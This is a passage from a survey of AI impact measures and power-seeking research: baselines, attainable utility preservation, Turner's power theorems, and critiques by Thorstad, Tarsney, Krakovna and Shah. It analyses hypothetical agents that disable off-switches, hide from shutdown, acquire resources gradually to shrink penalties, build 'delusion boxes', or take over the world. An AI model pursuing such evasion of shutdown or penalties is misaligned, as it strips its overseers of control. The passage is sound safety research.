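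Krakovna and colleagues also ran a version of Correction, the off-switch world. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the decrease-only forms of relative reachability and attainable utility but not under the absolute forms, as in Turner's experiments. With the starting-state baseline, however, the agent left the switch alone in Krakovna's version and failed in Turner's.

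### Why the stepwise baseline passes, and what it assumes

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop offsetting. In the vase world, its comparisons go as follows:

- When the agent takes the vase off the belt, doing nothing would have left it there. The agent pays a penalty once, on the step on which it earns 50 points.
- When it then stays put, its action and the no-op have the same result, and the penalty is zero.
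- If it puts the vase back, doing nothing would have kept the vase safe. The agent pays again and earns nothing.

For a similar reason, the agent has no incentive to interfere with the sushi. The dish moves along the belt whether the agent walks or waits, so the agent receives no penalty when the person eats. With this baseline, an agent that does nothing always has a penalty of zero, so it automatically passes the no-task test for interference.

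Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about what makes the surroundings suitable for people's goals. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody has already arranged things well, as when a cook lays the tables before opening time. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way are arranging them, as the belt does when it delivers food. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes continually adjust to what the agent does. If the robot parks in an aisle, the waiters start using another one, and the robot should not treat their new route as damage to reverse.

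This last assumption is reasonable where people are present and can respond, but weaker in an empty building. If a robot leaves a tap running on a Friday evening, then from the next step onwards doing nothing leads to a flooded room, so turning the tap off counts as an impact. An inaction rollout at the moment the robot opens the tap can penalize it for the flood in advance, but the robot still gains nothing by preventing the flood afterwards.

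For this reason, Krakovna changed her mind about the stepwise baseline. The 2019 version of the relative reachability paper favoured it, but the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to clean up after itself. Lindner and colleagues distinguish good from bad offsetting by the purpose of the original change. A robot that goes shopping opens the front door only to get out, so it should close the door again. A robot that rescues the vase should not undo the rescue, because the vase's survival was the purpose.

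An agent that uses the inaction baseline must be able to tell these apart. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), proposed leaving this distinction to the primary reward in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In the vase world, the designers would give 1 point for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for removing it from the belt. The agent would then lose reward by putting it back. On this view, a badly written reward partly caused the offsetting.

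Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is rewarded for maintaining. Many tasks have no final state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. Filan raised a more basic problem on AXRP. If an AI system develops a cure for cancer, the aim is for people to live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't. None of these effects happen in the inaction baseline, and nobody could list them all in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer.

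Vika's post describes a compromise that restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has rescued the vase, its actions are compared with a world in which the vase is safe and the agent does nothing more. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. An agent that earns a small reward for every step toward its goal would restart its baseline constantly, which would bring back the drawbacks of the stepwise version.

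The inaction baseline has a further problem when an agent runs for years, because the real world becomes less and less like one in which the agent had never acted. Naiff and Goel note that reversing an old change can do severe harm, since people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest comparing the agent's plan for the next several steps with doing nothing over the same steps. The robot would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to demolish a bridge it had built ten years earlier. This limited window would still miss harm that appears after it ends, and within it the agent could still offset effects that it should leave alone.

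### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

All the inaction baselines need a definition of doing nothing. In a gridworld, the designers include a no-op among the actions. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is often harmless, as when a cleaning robot stands still, but that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because an AI system may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

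Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any point results in a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Even more strangely, the AUP formula penalizes the agent for avoiding the crash, because it counts gains as well as losses. Suppose that the agent's auxiliary abilities add up to 1 if it steers round the bend and to 0.05 if it crashes. Steering then changes the total by 0.95, and dividing by the scale of 0.05 gives 19. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 12.7 points for staying on the road and zero for crashing. If spilling the coffee lowers the total from 1 to 0.99, the penalty falls slightly, to 12.6, because the total is now closer to its value after a crash.

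Krakovna and colleagues partly defend such baselines in their 2020 paper. They intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe, whereas Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. If something bad would have happened without the agent, the defence goes, the agent did not cause it and should not be penalised for it. This works for an agent that was never switched on, since that agent is not responsible for accidents elsewhere. It is less convincing for the stepwise baseline and the moving car, where the crash is the default only because the agent decided to drive at speed.

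The same difficulty appears when we ask what impact other drivers have on someone's journey. If we compare their driving with suddenly doing nothing, everyone who keeps driving normally has an enormous impact, because doing nothing would cause a pile-up. If we compare it with never having left home, the roads in the baseline are empty, and ordinary traffic counts as a large impact.

A more natural baseline might be what people expected the agent to do. Normal driving would then have almost no impact, and falling asleep at the wheel would have a great deal. But an engineer would have to find out what people expected, and different people expect different things. Even one person may be surprised by an event and feel a moment later that it was predictable. Any damage that people had come to expect from the agent would also count as little or no impact.

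In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in place of the no-op at each step. For the car, this could be a simple program that keeps to its lane. AUP would then be a way to improve on the simple policy without departing too far from it. However, the agent would not be penalized for any side effect that the simple policy also causes. Designers would also have to decide what to train the simple policy on. Krakovna and colleagues had considered "following the road" as a baseline for the car, and warned that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

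Designers could instead name a safe action themselves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* generalizes the AUP penalty to allow this, replacing the original's no-op with a "distinguished baseline action". The formula works equally well with braking as the baseline, but braking is only safe if no lorry is close behind. Experts could write a full policy that takes the lorry into account. Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and only sometimes feasible, and they regard the choice of a safe baseline for continuous control as an open problem. Choosing a baseline this way also requires designers to foresee what is safe in each situation.

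Using the agent's current state as the baseline would avoid the need for a default action. Turner liked this idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that lets someone switch it off loses nearly all its attainable utility compared with its current state, so it would receive a heavy penalty.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the world without an agent, but represent it with a separate set of transition probabilities rather than an action. These probabilities describe how the world changes if nobody deploys the agent. This avoids treating a car with no AI driver as a car with an unconscious one. It also distinguishes an absent robot from one that is standing still, which can have effects of its own if the robot is blocking a doorway. People carry on with their lives in this baseline.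 In a gridworld example, the baseline's value to the designers is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state that people have already achieved and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make.

Marklund and colleagues use this baseline to define how bad an outcome is according to what the designers really want, not as a penalty for an agent to calculate. An agent that used the baseline to calculate a penalty would need to predict how the world would have developed without the agent, and could still gain by undoing its own successes. In 2021, Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that there might be no elegant choice of baseline, and that designers would then have to pick one that was "not too bad in practice".

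## An agent that can acquire money, machines or control

The environments with crates, sushi and vases contain almost nothing that an agent could accumulate. In other environments, an agent might earn money, buy equipment, copy passwords or persuade people to work for it. It can do all this without breaking anything, so a penalty for damage alone would not discourage it.

Turner meant AUP to cover acquisition from the start. His 2018 post proposing the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, presents it as a major step towards neutralizing three drives that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had expected in advanced AI: to improve itself, to protect itself and to acquire resources.

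### Why a resource counts as impact

Money counts as impact under AUP because it raises attainable utility for many goals at once. Suppose an agent has five auxiliary goals with equal attainable utilities, each goal starts to yield reward only when its own project is complete, and γ is 0.9. A specialized tool that completes one project two steps sooner raises that goal's attainable utility by 23% (a factor of 1/0.81) and the total by about 5%. Enough money to hire help that completes all five projects two steps sooner raises the total by 23%. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.03 points for the tool and 0.16 for the money.

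A bank transfer is a small physical change, since it alters only a few digits in a database. A measure based on a list of facts about the world would mostly detect what the agent later did with the money. AUP penalizes the transfer on the step when it happens, even if the agent never spends the money.

The penalty also has a maximum of λ for losses but no upper limit for gains. Doubling the total gives a penalty of λ, and multiplying it by ten gives 9λ, or about 6 points.

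### Gains as well as losses

A penalty based only on decreases would not count the money or an escape from shutdown. Turner and colleagues gave the escape as their reason for counting increases. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running, again with γ = 0.9, and the designers will switch the agent off after the present step unless it hides now. If it does nothing, it receives only 1, so its attainable utility is 1. If it hides permanently, its attainable utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

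| Deviation measure | Change counted if the agent hides | Penalty at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Decreases only | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute change | 9 | 6.03 |

Under the absolute version, the penalty for hiding far outweighs the 1 point the task is worth. The agent also has no reason to switch itself off early, since that would lower its attainable utility and so be penalized. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it.

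An agent that buys a machine gives up money and so becomes worse at goals that need money. If it steals the machine instead and nobody pursues it, all its abilities stay the same or rise. A decrease-only penalty therefore deters the purchase but not the theft. A penalty on absolute change applies to both, but it can still be larger for the purchase, because it adds the loss of money to the gain of a machine. Neither penalty counts the owner's loss.

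Penalizing gains in power has a drawback, because much useful work begins with becoming more capable. One reader asked Turner whether the penalty would apply to an AI that has to invent a better solar cell and starts by reading a materials science textbook, since that knowledge would help with many other goals. Turner replied that it depends on how much power the reading gains compared with other plans, and that the penalty is a trade-off that steers the agent away from power it doesn't need. Another reader doubted that such an agent could compete at all where one party's success is another's loss. Turner had already partly conceded this point, saying that the penalty holds back an agent with good goals as much as one with bad goals, so nobody should expect an AUP agent to protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems.

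Turner also thought that penalizing only increases would be enough to prevent an AI from taking over. That may be so, but such a penalty would not deter the factory robot from driving through the expensive machine.

### A machine that will still be there tomorrow

The penalty for a gain depends on what the agent could have done after waiting, so the penalty for some acquisitions is surprisingly small. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step for ever once a factory is running. With γ = 0.9, a running factory is worth 10, and each step of delay multiplies this by 0.9. The agent needs one machine, which takes one step to buy and another to install. If it buys the machine now, the factory will be running after two steps.

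If the agent idles for one step instead and the machine is still for sale, the agent buys it a step later and the factory starts after three steps. If another buyer has taken the machine, the agent has to have one built, and the factory starts after six steps.

| What the agent does now | Steps until the factory runs | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the machine | 2 | 8.10 |
| Idles, and the machine is still for sale | 3 | 7.29 |
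| Idles, and the machine has gone | 6 | 5.31 |

If the machine would still have been there, the scaled penalty for buying it is 0.67 × (8.10 − 7.29) / 7.29, or about 0.07. If it would have been gone, the penalty is 0.67 × (8.10 − 5.31) / 5.31, or about 0.35. The agent owns the same machine and can do the same things with it in both cases, but the penalty is nearly five times as large in the second.

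In general, an acquisition that brings the factory forward by k steps, compared with idling once, costs

λ × (1/γᵏ − 1)

with k equal to 1 if the machine waits and 4 if it doesn't. At the discount factor of the gridworld experiments, 0.996, the two penalties shrink to about 0.003 and 0.011.

Attainable utility already includes whatever the agent could obtain. By this measure, an agent that could buy the machine tomorrow is almost as capable as one that owns it, so the penalty for taking what is freely available is small. Likewise, if a bank's computer system has a flaw that nobody is about to repair, an agent that can exploit the flaw at any time has most of the attainable utility of one that has already done so.

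Waiting longer before comparing makes a difference only if the opportunity to buy the machine lapses in the meantime. Suppose the agent compares buying the machine and then idling for a week with idling for a week and a step, and the machine stays in its crate until the agent installs it. After the wait, an agent that has bought the machine needs one more step and has an attainable utility of 9. An agent that only waited needs two steps and has 8.1, provided the machine is still for sale. The ratio between them is the same as before, and so is the penalty, at 0.07. If another buyer would have taken the machine on the third day, the penalty rises to 0.35, because the longer comparison includes the lost opportunity and the one-step comparison does not.

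Even when opportunities lapse, an agent can reduce its total penalty by growing gradually. The AUP formula divides each change in ability by the agent's present ability, so a given gain is penalized less once the agent is powerful. Suppose that an agent becomes ten times as capable through 24 small acquisitions, each adding about 10% and each available only at that moment. Each acquisition incurs a penalty of about 0.067 points, for a total of about 1.6. A single tenfold jump would incur a penalty of 6.

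### The goal of staying switched on

In a 2020 essay, Turner was more hopeful about penalizing gains in power. He considered a very capable agent with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. An agent with money, copies of itself and control over its surroundings is hard to switch off, so the ability to stay on might serve as a proxy for power in general. Turner claimed that this goal would correctly penalize hoarding resources, evading an immediate shutdown and taking over the world. If the comparison was made after a week's wait, he thought it would penalize all the classic scenarios of AI catastrophe, without the designers having to supply any information on human values.

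The machine example suggests when this works. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 per day with a daily discount factor of 0.99, so staying on forever is worth 100. The agent can seize control today and make itself impossible to switch off, or it can idle for a week and do so then if it is still running. The designers switch it off during that idle week with probability p. The agent's attainable utility after the week is 100 if it has seized control and 100 × (1 − p) if it has idled. The penalty for the takeover is 0.67 × p / (1 − p).

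If shutdown during the week is certain, the penalty has no upper limit, which fits Turner's claim. If the probability of shutdown is 10%, the penalty for seizing control of the world is 0.07 points, the same as for buying the machine. The penalty deters a takeover that would bring the agent one extra point of primary reward only if the probability of shutdown is above 60%. Designers could raise λ, but this would also increase the penalty for every ordinary gain in ability that the task requires.

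Turner raised a version of this difficulty when he observed that confining a superintelligent AI to a sealed computer hardly reduces what it could achieve if it acted optimally. He wondered whether anything short of shutdown would change its power much. He also described a loophole in which the agent builds a device that detects any attempt to pursue the staying-on goal and limits the agent to its original chance of survival. The agent's measured ability to stay on wouldn't change, while it could gain any other power it wanted. Turner proposed using the agent's own goal in the penalty instead, but that has other difficulties.

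### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner explains why limiting power should prevent catastrophe with what he named the catastrophic convergence conjecture: goals that don't match what people want tend to make catastrophic plans optimal because those plans gain power. He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is an "objective" catastrophe because it does this to almost everyone, whatever their goals.

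The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that humanity's prospects remain reasonably good as long as people still control the future, because people with time, energy and resources can recover from most setbacks. The second is that an AI would realistically take that control away only to achieve its own goal better. An agent told to make paperclips would have reason to take control even without any hostility toward people, because they use land and electricity that could go into paperclips, and they might switch the agent off.

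Turner inferred from this that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. The designers could then give it an imperfect goal, penalize gains in power, and correct the goal later. Readers objected that even if bad goals lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, removing the incentive for power might not prevent catastrophe, because there could be other routes. Turner answered that he meant the stronger claim that if the best plan for a goal is catastrophic, and the goal isn't "evil" in the sense of valuing harm for its own sake, then the plan is catastrophic because of power-seeking. The inference does follow from this version, though this version is harder to establish and still describes a tendency rather than a guarantee.

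A reader raised a difficult case, a health assistant rewarded for how rarely its patient is ill. The assistant might kill the patient to prevent future illness, which would gain it no power. Turner accepted that an agent could do such things but did not count them as catastrophes in his sense, since humanity would survive them. He also allowed for larger accidents, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and so setting off a nuclear war. The conjecture excludes these because it concerns plans that are optimal for the agent, not its mistakes.

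The weaker step in the argument is the one from the conjecture to the formula. The conjecture is about power in the everyday sense, in which an agent that has seized a bank is more powerful than one that could seize it but hasn't. AUP measures the change in attainable utility compared with waiting, and the two agents may be nearly equal on that measure. The inference would therefore support a penalty on power in the everyday sense, but would give only limited support to the penalty that the agent computes.

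Turner later added a warning to these essays. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system trained on it, because reward shapes the system's behaviour during training but does not necessarily become its goal.

### Power as average attainable utility

The conjecture depends on an older idea, instrumental convergence: some things, such as money and staying alive, are useful for so many different goals that agents with almost any goal have reason to want them. To prove a version of this, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, first defined power. They took a probability distribution D over reward functions and averaged the attainable utility of a state s over all of them:

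Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R drawn from D of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as a single step's reward. An action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power.

In the illustration, an agent can be shut down or in one of two rooms. If the rewards of all states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, its power is as follows.

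| Where the agent is | What it can do from then on | Power at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left room | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 0.59 |
| Right room | Stay in either of two states, or alternate | 0.67 |

A shut-down agent gets one random number, which averages 1/2, while an agent in the right room can pick the larger of two, which averages 2/3.

This definition is close to what AUP penalizes. AUP adds up the absolute changes in attainable utility across the auxiliary goals, and that sum is never smaller than the change in their total. An action that raises average attainable utility well above its level after a no-op therefore always incurs a penalty. The definition also has the weakness shown by the machine example. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the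 power of those states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.996 that is 0.004, however different the two states look. So if an agent can take control in one step and hand it back in the next, having control gives it almost no extra power under this definition.

### What the theorems prove

The theorems compare sets of options, where an option is the amount of discounted time the agent would spend in each state under some policy. One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. The right room contains a copy of the left room, and each room contains a copy of shutdown.

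Two results matter most for the argument, and both hold for any γ below 1:

- If the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions.
- If two actions lead to separate parts of the world, which the agent can't reach by any other action, and the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other, then the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal under most reward functions.

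"Most" has a special meaning in these theorems. Of all the ways to rearrange any distribution over reward functions by moving rewards from one state to another, at least as many favour the side with more options as favour the other side. For example, suppose an agent which cares about the distant future can settle in any of 99 states if it keeps running, and in only one if it shuts down. If all 100 states have different rewards, shutdown is best in one arrangement in every hundred.

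The theorems hold under fairly strict conditions: the world has a finite number of states, the reward depends on the state, the agent follows an optimal policy, and the relabelling works exactly. They also describe a tendency across goals, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) notes that gaining power can be a detour for a particular goal. For example, an agent that wants only to reach the next room gains nothing by going to the bank first. The proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Extrapolating from them, Turner, Smith and their co-authors conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

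Turner's thesis extends the results from optimal policies to a wide class of decision procedures whose behaviour designers can redirect by changing a parameter. It also shows that as more power is at stake, a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking. The thesis makes more modest claims about prevention than the 2018 post. It presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and Turner writes that he has no approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

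### Thorstad's objections

Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems establish about real AI systems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that fears of an AI takeover depend on a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence, namely that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue something so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity. He points out that money is useful for most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, a theorem about keeping options open doesn't establish that an agent would sacrifice everything else to do so.

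He also objects to counting rearranged reward functions. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts make helping her the wrong choice, but this gives no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Thorstad (2026) develops the point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent maximizes the values it has, so the shuffled values don't affect what it does. They would matter if small differences in design or training could easily have produced them, but showing that requires a separate argument about how designers and training work.

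One of his objections, the Dreamland problem, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is true, and designers have an easy way to retire dangerous agents, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would choose, which undermines the argument about shutdown.

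Dreamland is also a problem for AUP with random auxiliary goals. Suppose an agent can enter a Dreamland of 1,000 states at any time, and each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The highest of 1,000 such rewards averages 0.9990, so the agent can already get close to the maximum reward on almost any goal. If it gains control of 1,000 states in the real world, the average rises only to 0.9995, so the penalty is close to zero. Designers can avoid this by choosing auxiliary goals that ignore differences between dreams, but they then have to decide which differences are real.

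Thorstad concludes that the theorems give little direct support to the prediction of catastrophe, which has to rest on other arguments. He doesn't dispute the proofs or claim to have shown that AI systems won't seek power. He also finds the informal arguments for catastrophe unconvincing, partly because language models understand moral instructions. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence, because the reply shows only that the model can recognize the objection, and Turner had already granted in his thesis that an AI might know what people want and still not do it.

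Most of this criticism doesn't undermine the case for a penalty. Designers who use AUP already suspect that they have written the wrong reward function, and they can want protection in case their agent seeks power even if they don't believe that most possible agents would. The criticism is a bigger problem for Turner's conjecture, because the conjecture is meant to explain why badly aimed goals end in catastrophe.

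### Power when nobody knows the agent's goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence in a more general setting. He replaces streams of reward with decision trees, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices and ends at some outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes it could bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

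If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney argues that survival and free information fit this pattern, because a surviving or better-informed agent could usually still act as it would have otherwise. Money and computing power also fit the pattern, but under more idealized assumptions.

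Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. With a shield, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. With a lever, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the shield, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the lever, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Neither device gives more power in a sense that holds for both agents.

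AUP's designers therefore have to choose auxiliary goals, because there is no neutral measure of power to use instead. The lever would count as the larger gain if each goal rewarded a single state, whereas the shield would if the goals were satisfied in almost every state.

The ambiguity lessens as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, so an agent with a good chance of coming close to it would usually have reason to try, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt would require giving up too much. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts much less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing more of it is risky. He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything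 like random goals.

He also leaves open how far one agent's power comes at the expense of others. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza the others suggested, each has absolute power over the order. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else can prevent it. A penalty on the agent's own gains in power protects other people's power in the second situation, but not when the agent can weaken them without gaining power itself.

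## An agent penalised for getting better at its own goal

Turner raised the goal of staying switched on but abandoned it later in the same 2020 essay. The device that holds the agent's measured chance of survival constant was one example of a general weakness. A capable agent looks for plans that earn a lot of primary reward at little penalty. Some of those plans may give it enormous power to pursue its own goal without changing its ability at the auxiliary goal, and they will score best. Turner later told a reader that random auxiliary goals have the same flaw, because an agent could build a "delusion box" that keeps its ability at each of them constant.

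His remedy follows from the convergence conjecture. If an agent gains power to achieve its own goal better, the designers can penalise it for becoming better able to achieve that goal, which they know because they wrote the primary reward. An agent built to make paperclips, for example, can't hide a gain in its ability to make them, because the penalty measures that ability.

### Four changes to the formula

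With a single auxiliary goal, the original penalty is

λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, no-op)| / Q_aux(s, no-op)

Turner first replaced the auxiliary goal with the primary reward, so that Q_aux became Q. This closes the loophole but creates a new fault. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each paperclip, can make one on every step and never runs out of wire. Making a paperclip doesn't change how much it can earn later, but it is still penalised for making one. Q includes the reward for the present step, so it is 1 higher for making a paperclip than for idling.

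To fix this, Turner left out the immediate reward. Let F(a) be the expected value of V in the state that follows action a, or how well the agent could do from the next step onwards. The numerator becomes |F(a) − F(no-op)|, so the agent can earn any amount of reward now without penalty, provided its prospects are the same as if it had done nothing. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to maximise its immediate reward at each step.

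The next change concerns the scale. Dividing by Q(s, no-op) makes the penalty lighter as the agent becomes more powerful, and Turner thought it should do the opposite. If 1 is the best possible result, an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He therefore divided by V(s) − Q(s, no-op), the amount the agent loses by idling for one step instead of taking its best action. Even a tiny gain in ability then counts heavily if idling would have cost the agent just as little. (If idling is the best action, the divisor is zero, and the agent simply idles.)

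Finally, Turner stopped counting decreases. An agent that gives up its best plan for a milder one often becomes less able to earn its primary reward, and the designers want it to be free to do so. The reward that the agent maximizes is now

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(F(a) − F(no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Turner thought the choice of no-op hardly mattered any more. He wrote that a random action would do unless it systematically helped the agent with its goal.

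### A coil of wire and a wire mill

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a batch of paperclips and owns one coil of wire. It can idle, bend the coil into paperclips, or use the wire to pick the lock of a wire mill and take the mill over. Bending the coil earns 1 point at once and leaves the agent with nothing to work with. Taking the mill earns nothing now and 1 point on every later step for ever. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

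| Action | Reward now | F (ability from the next step) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Bend the coil | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take the mill | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The best action is to take the mill, so V(s) = 9, and idling for a step reduces this value by 0.9. The next table gives the penalty after each of Turner's changes.

| Change | Penalty for bending the coil | Penalty for taking the mill |
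|---|---|---|
| Use the primary reward | 0.88λ | 0.11λ |
| Ignore immediate reward | 1.11λ | 0.12λ |
| Scale by the disadvantage of inaction | 10λ | 1.11λ |
| Count only increases | 0 | 1.11λ |

Until the last change, the agent pays far more for the harmless action than for the takeover, because bending the coil uses up the wire it needs to get into the mill. The final formula reverses this. (Turner expected the penalty to stay below λ in general. It goes slightly above here because the divisor includes the discount factor and the top of the fraction doesn't.)

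The agent is penalised only once for taking over the mill, which then earns points forever. Taking the mill is worth 9 − 1.11λ in total and bending the coil is worth 1, so the agent bends the coil only if λ is above 7.2. At λ = 0.67, the value used in the gridworlds, it takes the mill.

### The upper-bound argument

The agent maximizes R′ rather than R. Might its ability to collect R′ soar, then, while its ability to collect R, which the penalty watches, stays flat? Turner answered that this is impossible. R′ is R minus a penalty that is never negative, so in every state

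V_R(s) ≥ V_R′(s)

He concluded that the designers can keep the agent from becoming very good at the penalised goal just by stopping it from becoming much better at the primary one.

The inequality is correct, but the upper bound V_R restrains the agent only if it is low. For a capable agent it is high from the start, because V_R already includes whatever the agent could seize. In the wire example with λ = 10, the agent's ability at the penalized goal is 1 before a takeover, because bending the coil is the best it can do after penalties. Taking over the mill raises that ability to 10, while its ability at the primary goal rises only from 9 to 10. The inequality therefore allows a tenfold gain in what the agent can actually collect.

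Turner noted in a footnote that V_R′ could still rise as far as V_R, but he did not think this mattered much. Because of it, though, the inequality does little to prevent the takeover. The scaling prevents it, by turning a rise of 1 in V_R into a penalty of more than λ.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper on power-seeking theorems, raised a related difficulty. In Turner's account, people feel an impact when they discover they can get more or less of what they want than they had believed. In a deterministic world, an agent that plans perfectly never makes such a discovery, because it knew from the beginning what would happen. The formula produces a number for such an agent only by comparing it with a less capable one that wastes a step. Shah thought the result would be quite different from the idea it was meant to capture.

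### One test, in the off-switch world

Turner checked the final formula in one gridworld, Correction. The model-free AUP agent with random auxiliary goals disables the switch and finishes the level when λ is 1 or less. With the own-goal penalty, the agent does so only when λ is 0.125 or less.

This looks like an eightfold improvement, but the formula suggests a less flattering explanation. Suppose an agent is walking to a goal that pays 1 point on arrival. Each step towards the goal raises its ability from V to V/γ, while idling leaves it at V. The penalty for the step is therefore

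λ × (V/γ − V) / (V − γV) = λ/γ

At γ = 0.996, the penalty for each step before the last is almost exactly λ, however far away the goal is. The last step has no penalty because the agent's future ability drops to zero once it has the reward. If the agent takes eight penalized steps to earn its one point, the total penalty equals the reward at λ = 1/8, or 0.125, which is the threshold Turner found.

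If this is the reason, the off-switch has little to do with the result. With λ above 0.125, the same agent would also refuse to walk down an empty corridor of the same length. (The older agent's threshold of 1 has a similar weakness, since above it that agent never finishes any level.)

One reader noticed the same problem in a more ordinary setting. An agent that makes paperclips must first move its arm towards the wire, which earns no reward but brings it closer to its goal. Turner agreed that the formula might penalize this movement heavily. He called this weird and said it was one reason he was not satisfied with the formula.

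### Doing nothing or taking over the world

Krakovna, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, objected strongly in the comments on the end of Turner's series. The penalty, Krakovna argued, pits the agent's task directly against itself. Depending on λ, she expected the agent either to do nothing or to maximize its reward as if the penalty were not there. She proposed testing it in an environment with three possible behaviours:

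- The agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.
- It puts the strawberry on the plate and takes over the world.
- It does nothing.

She wanted to see an agent that chose the first of these, rather than one that switched between the other two as λ changed.

Some made-up numbers show when this would happen. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for getting the strawberry onto the plate and has only one attempt. It needs three moves to get into position, and the attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7, because people may get in the way. Taking over the world takes one extra step and makes success certain. With γ close to 1, each move costs about λ. So does the takeover, since it too brings a certain success one step nearer. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the plans are worth:

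| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Strawberry only | 0.7 − 3λ |
| Strawberry and takeover | 1 − 4λ |

The agent takes over the world when λ is below 0.25 and does nothing when λ is above 0.25, so no value of λ produces the modest plan. But if the unaided attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, the modest plan is best for any λ between about 0.1 and 0.3. Krakovna's prediction therefore holds only for some tasks, depending on how much the takeover improves the agent's chances.

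The formula penalises the agent by the step, so a step that conquers the world incurs the same penalty as one that moves an arm. Turner's case for starting with a high λ and lowering it slowly requires catastrophic plans to incur a much larger penalty than reasonable ones, for example at least ten times that of the most impactful reasonable plan. Here the takeover plan's penalty is only a third larger than the modest plan's. The wire example gave a better result because bending the coil takes a single step, which earns its reward at once.

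Shah doubted that the idea made sense even when stated in words. Optimizing for something means acting over time so that there is more of it, and becoming more able to optimize for it means acting now so that there can be more of it later. Only actions that produce results immediately fit the first definition without also fitting the second. An agent told to optimize for its goal without becoming more able to do so would therefore have to be too short-sighted to be useful.

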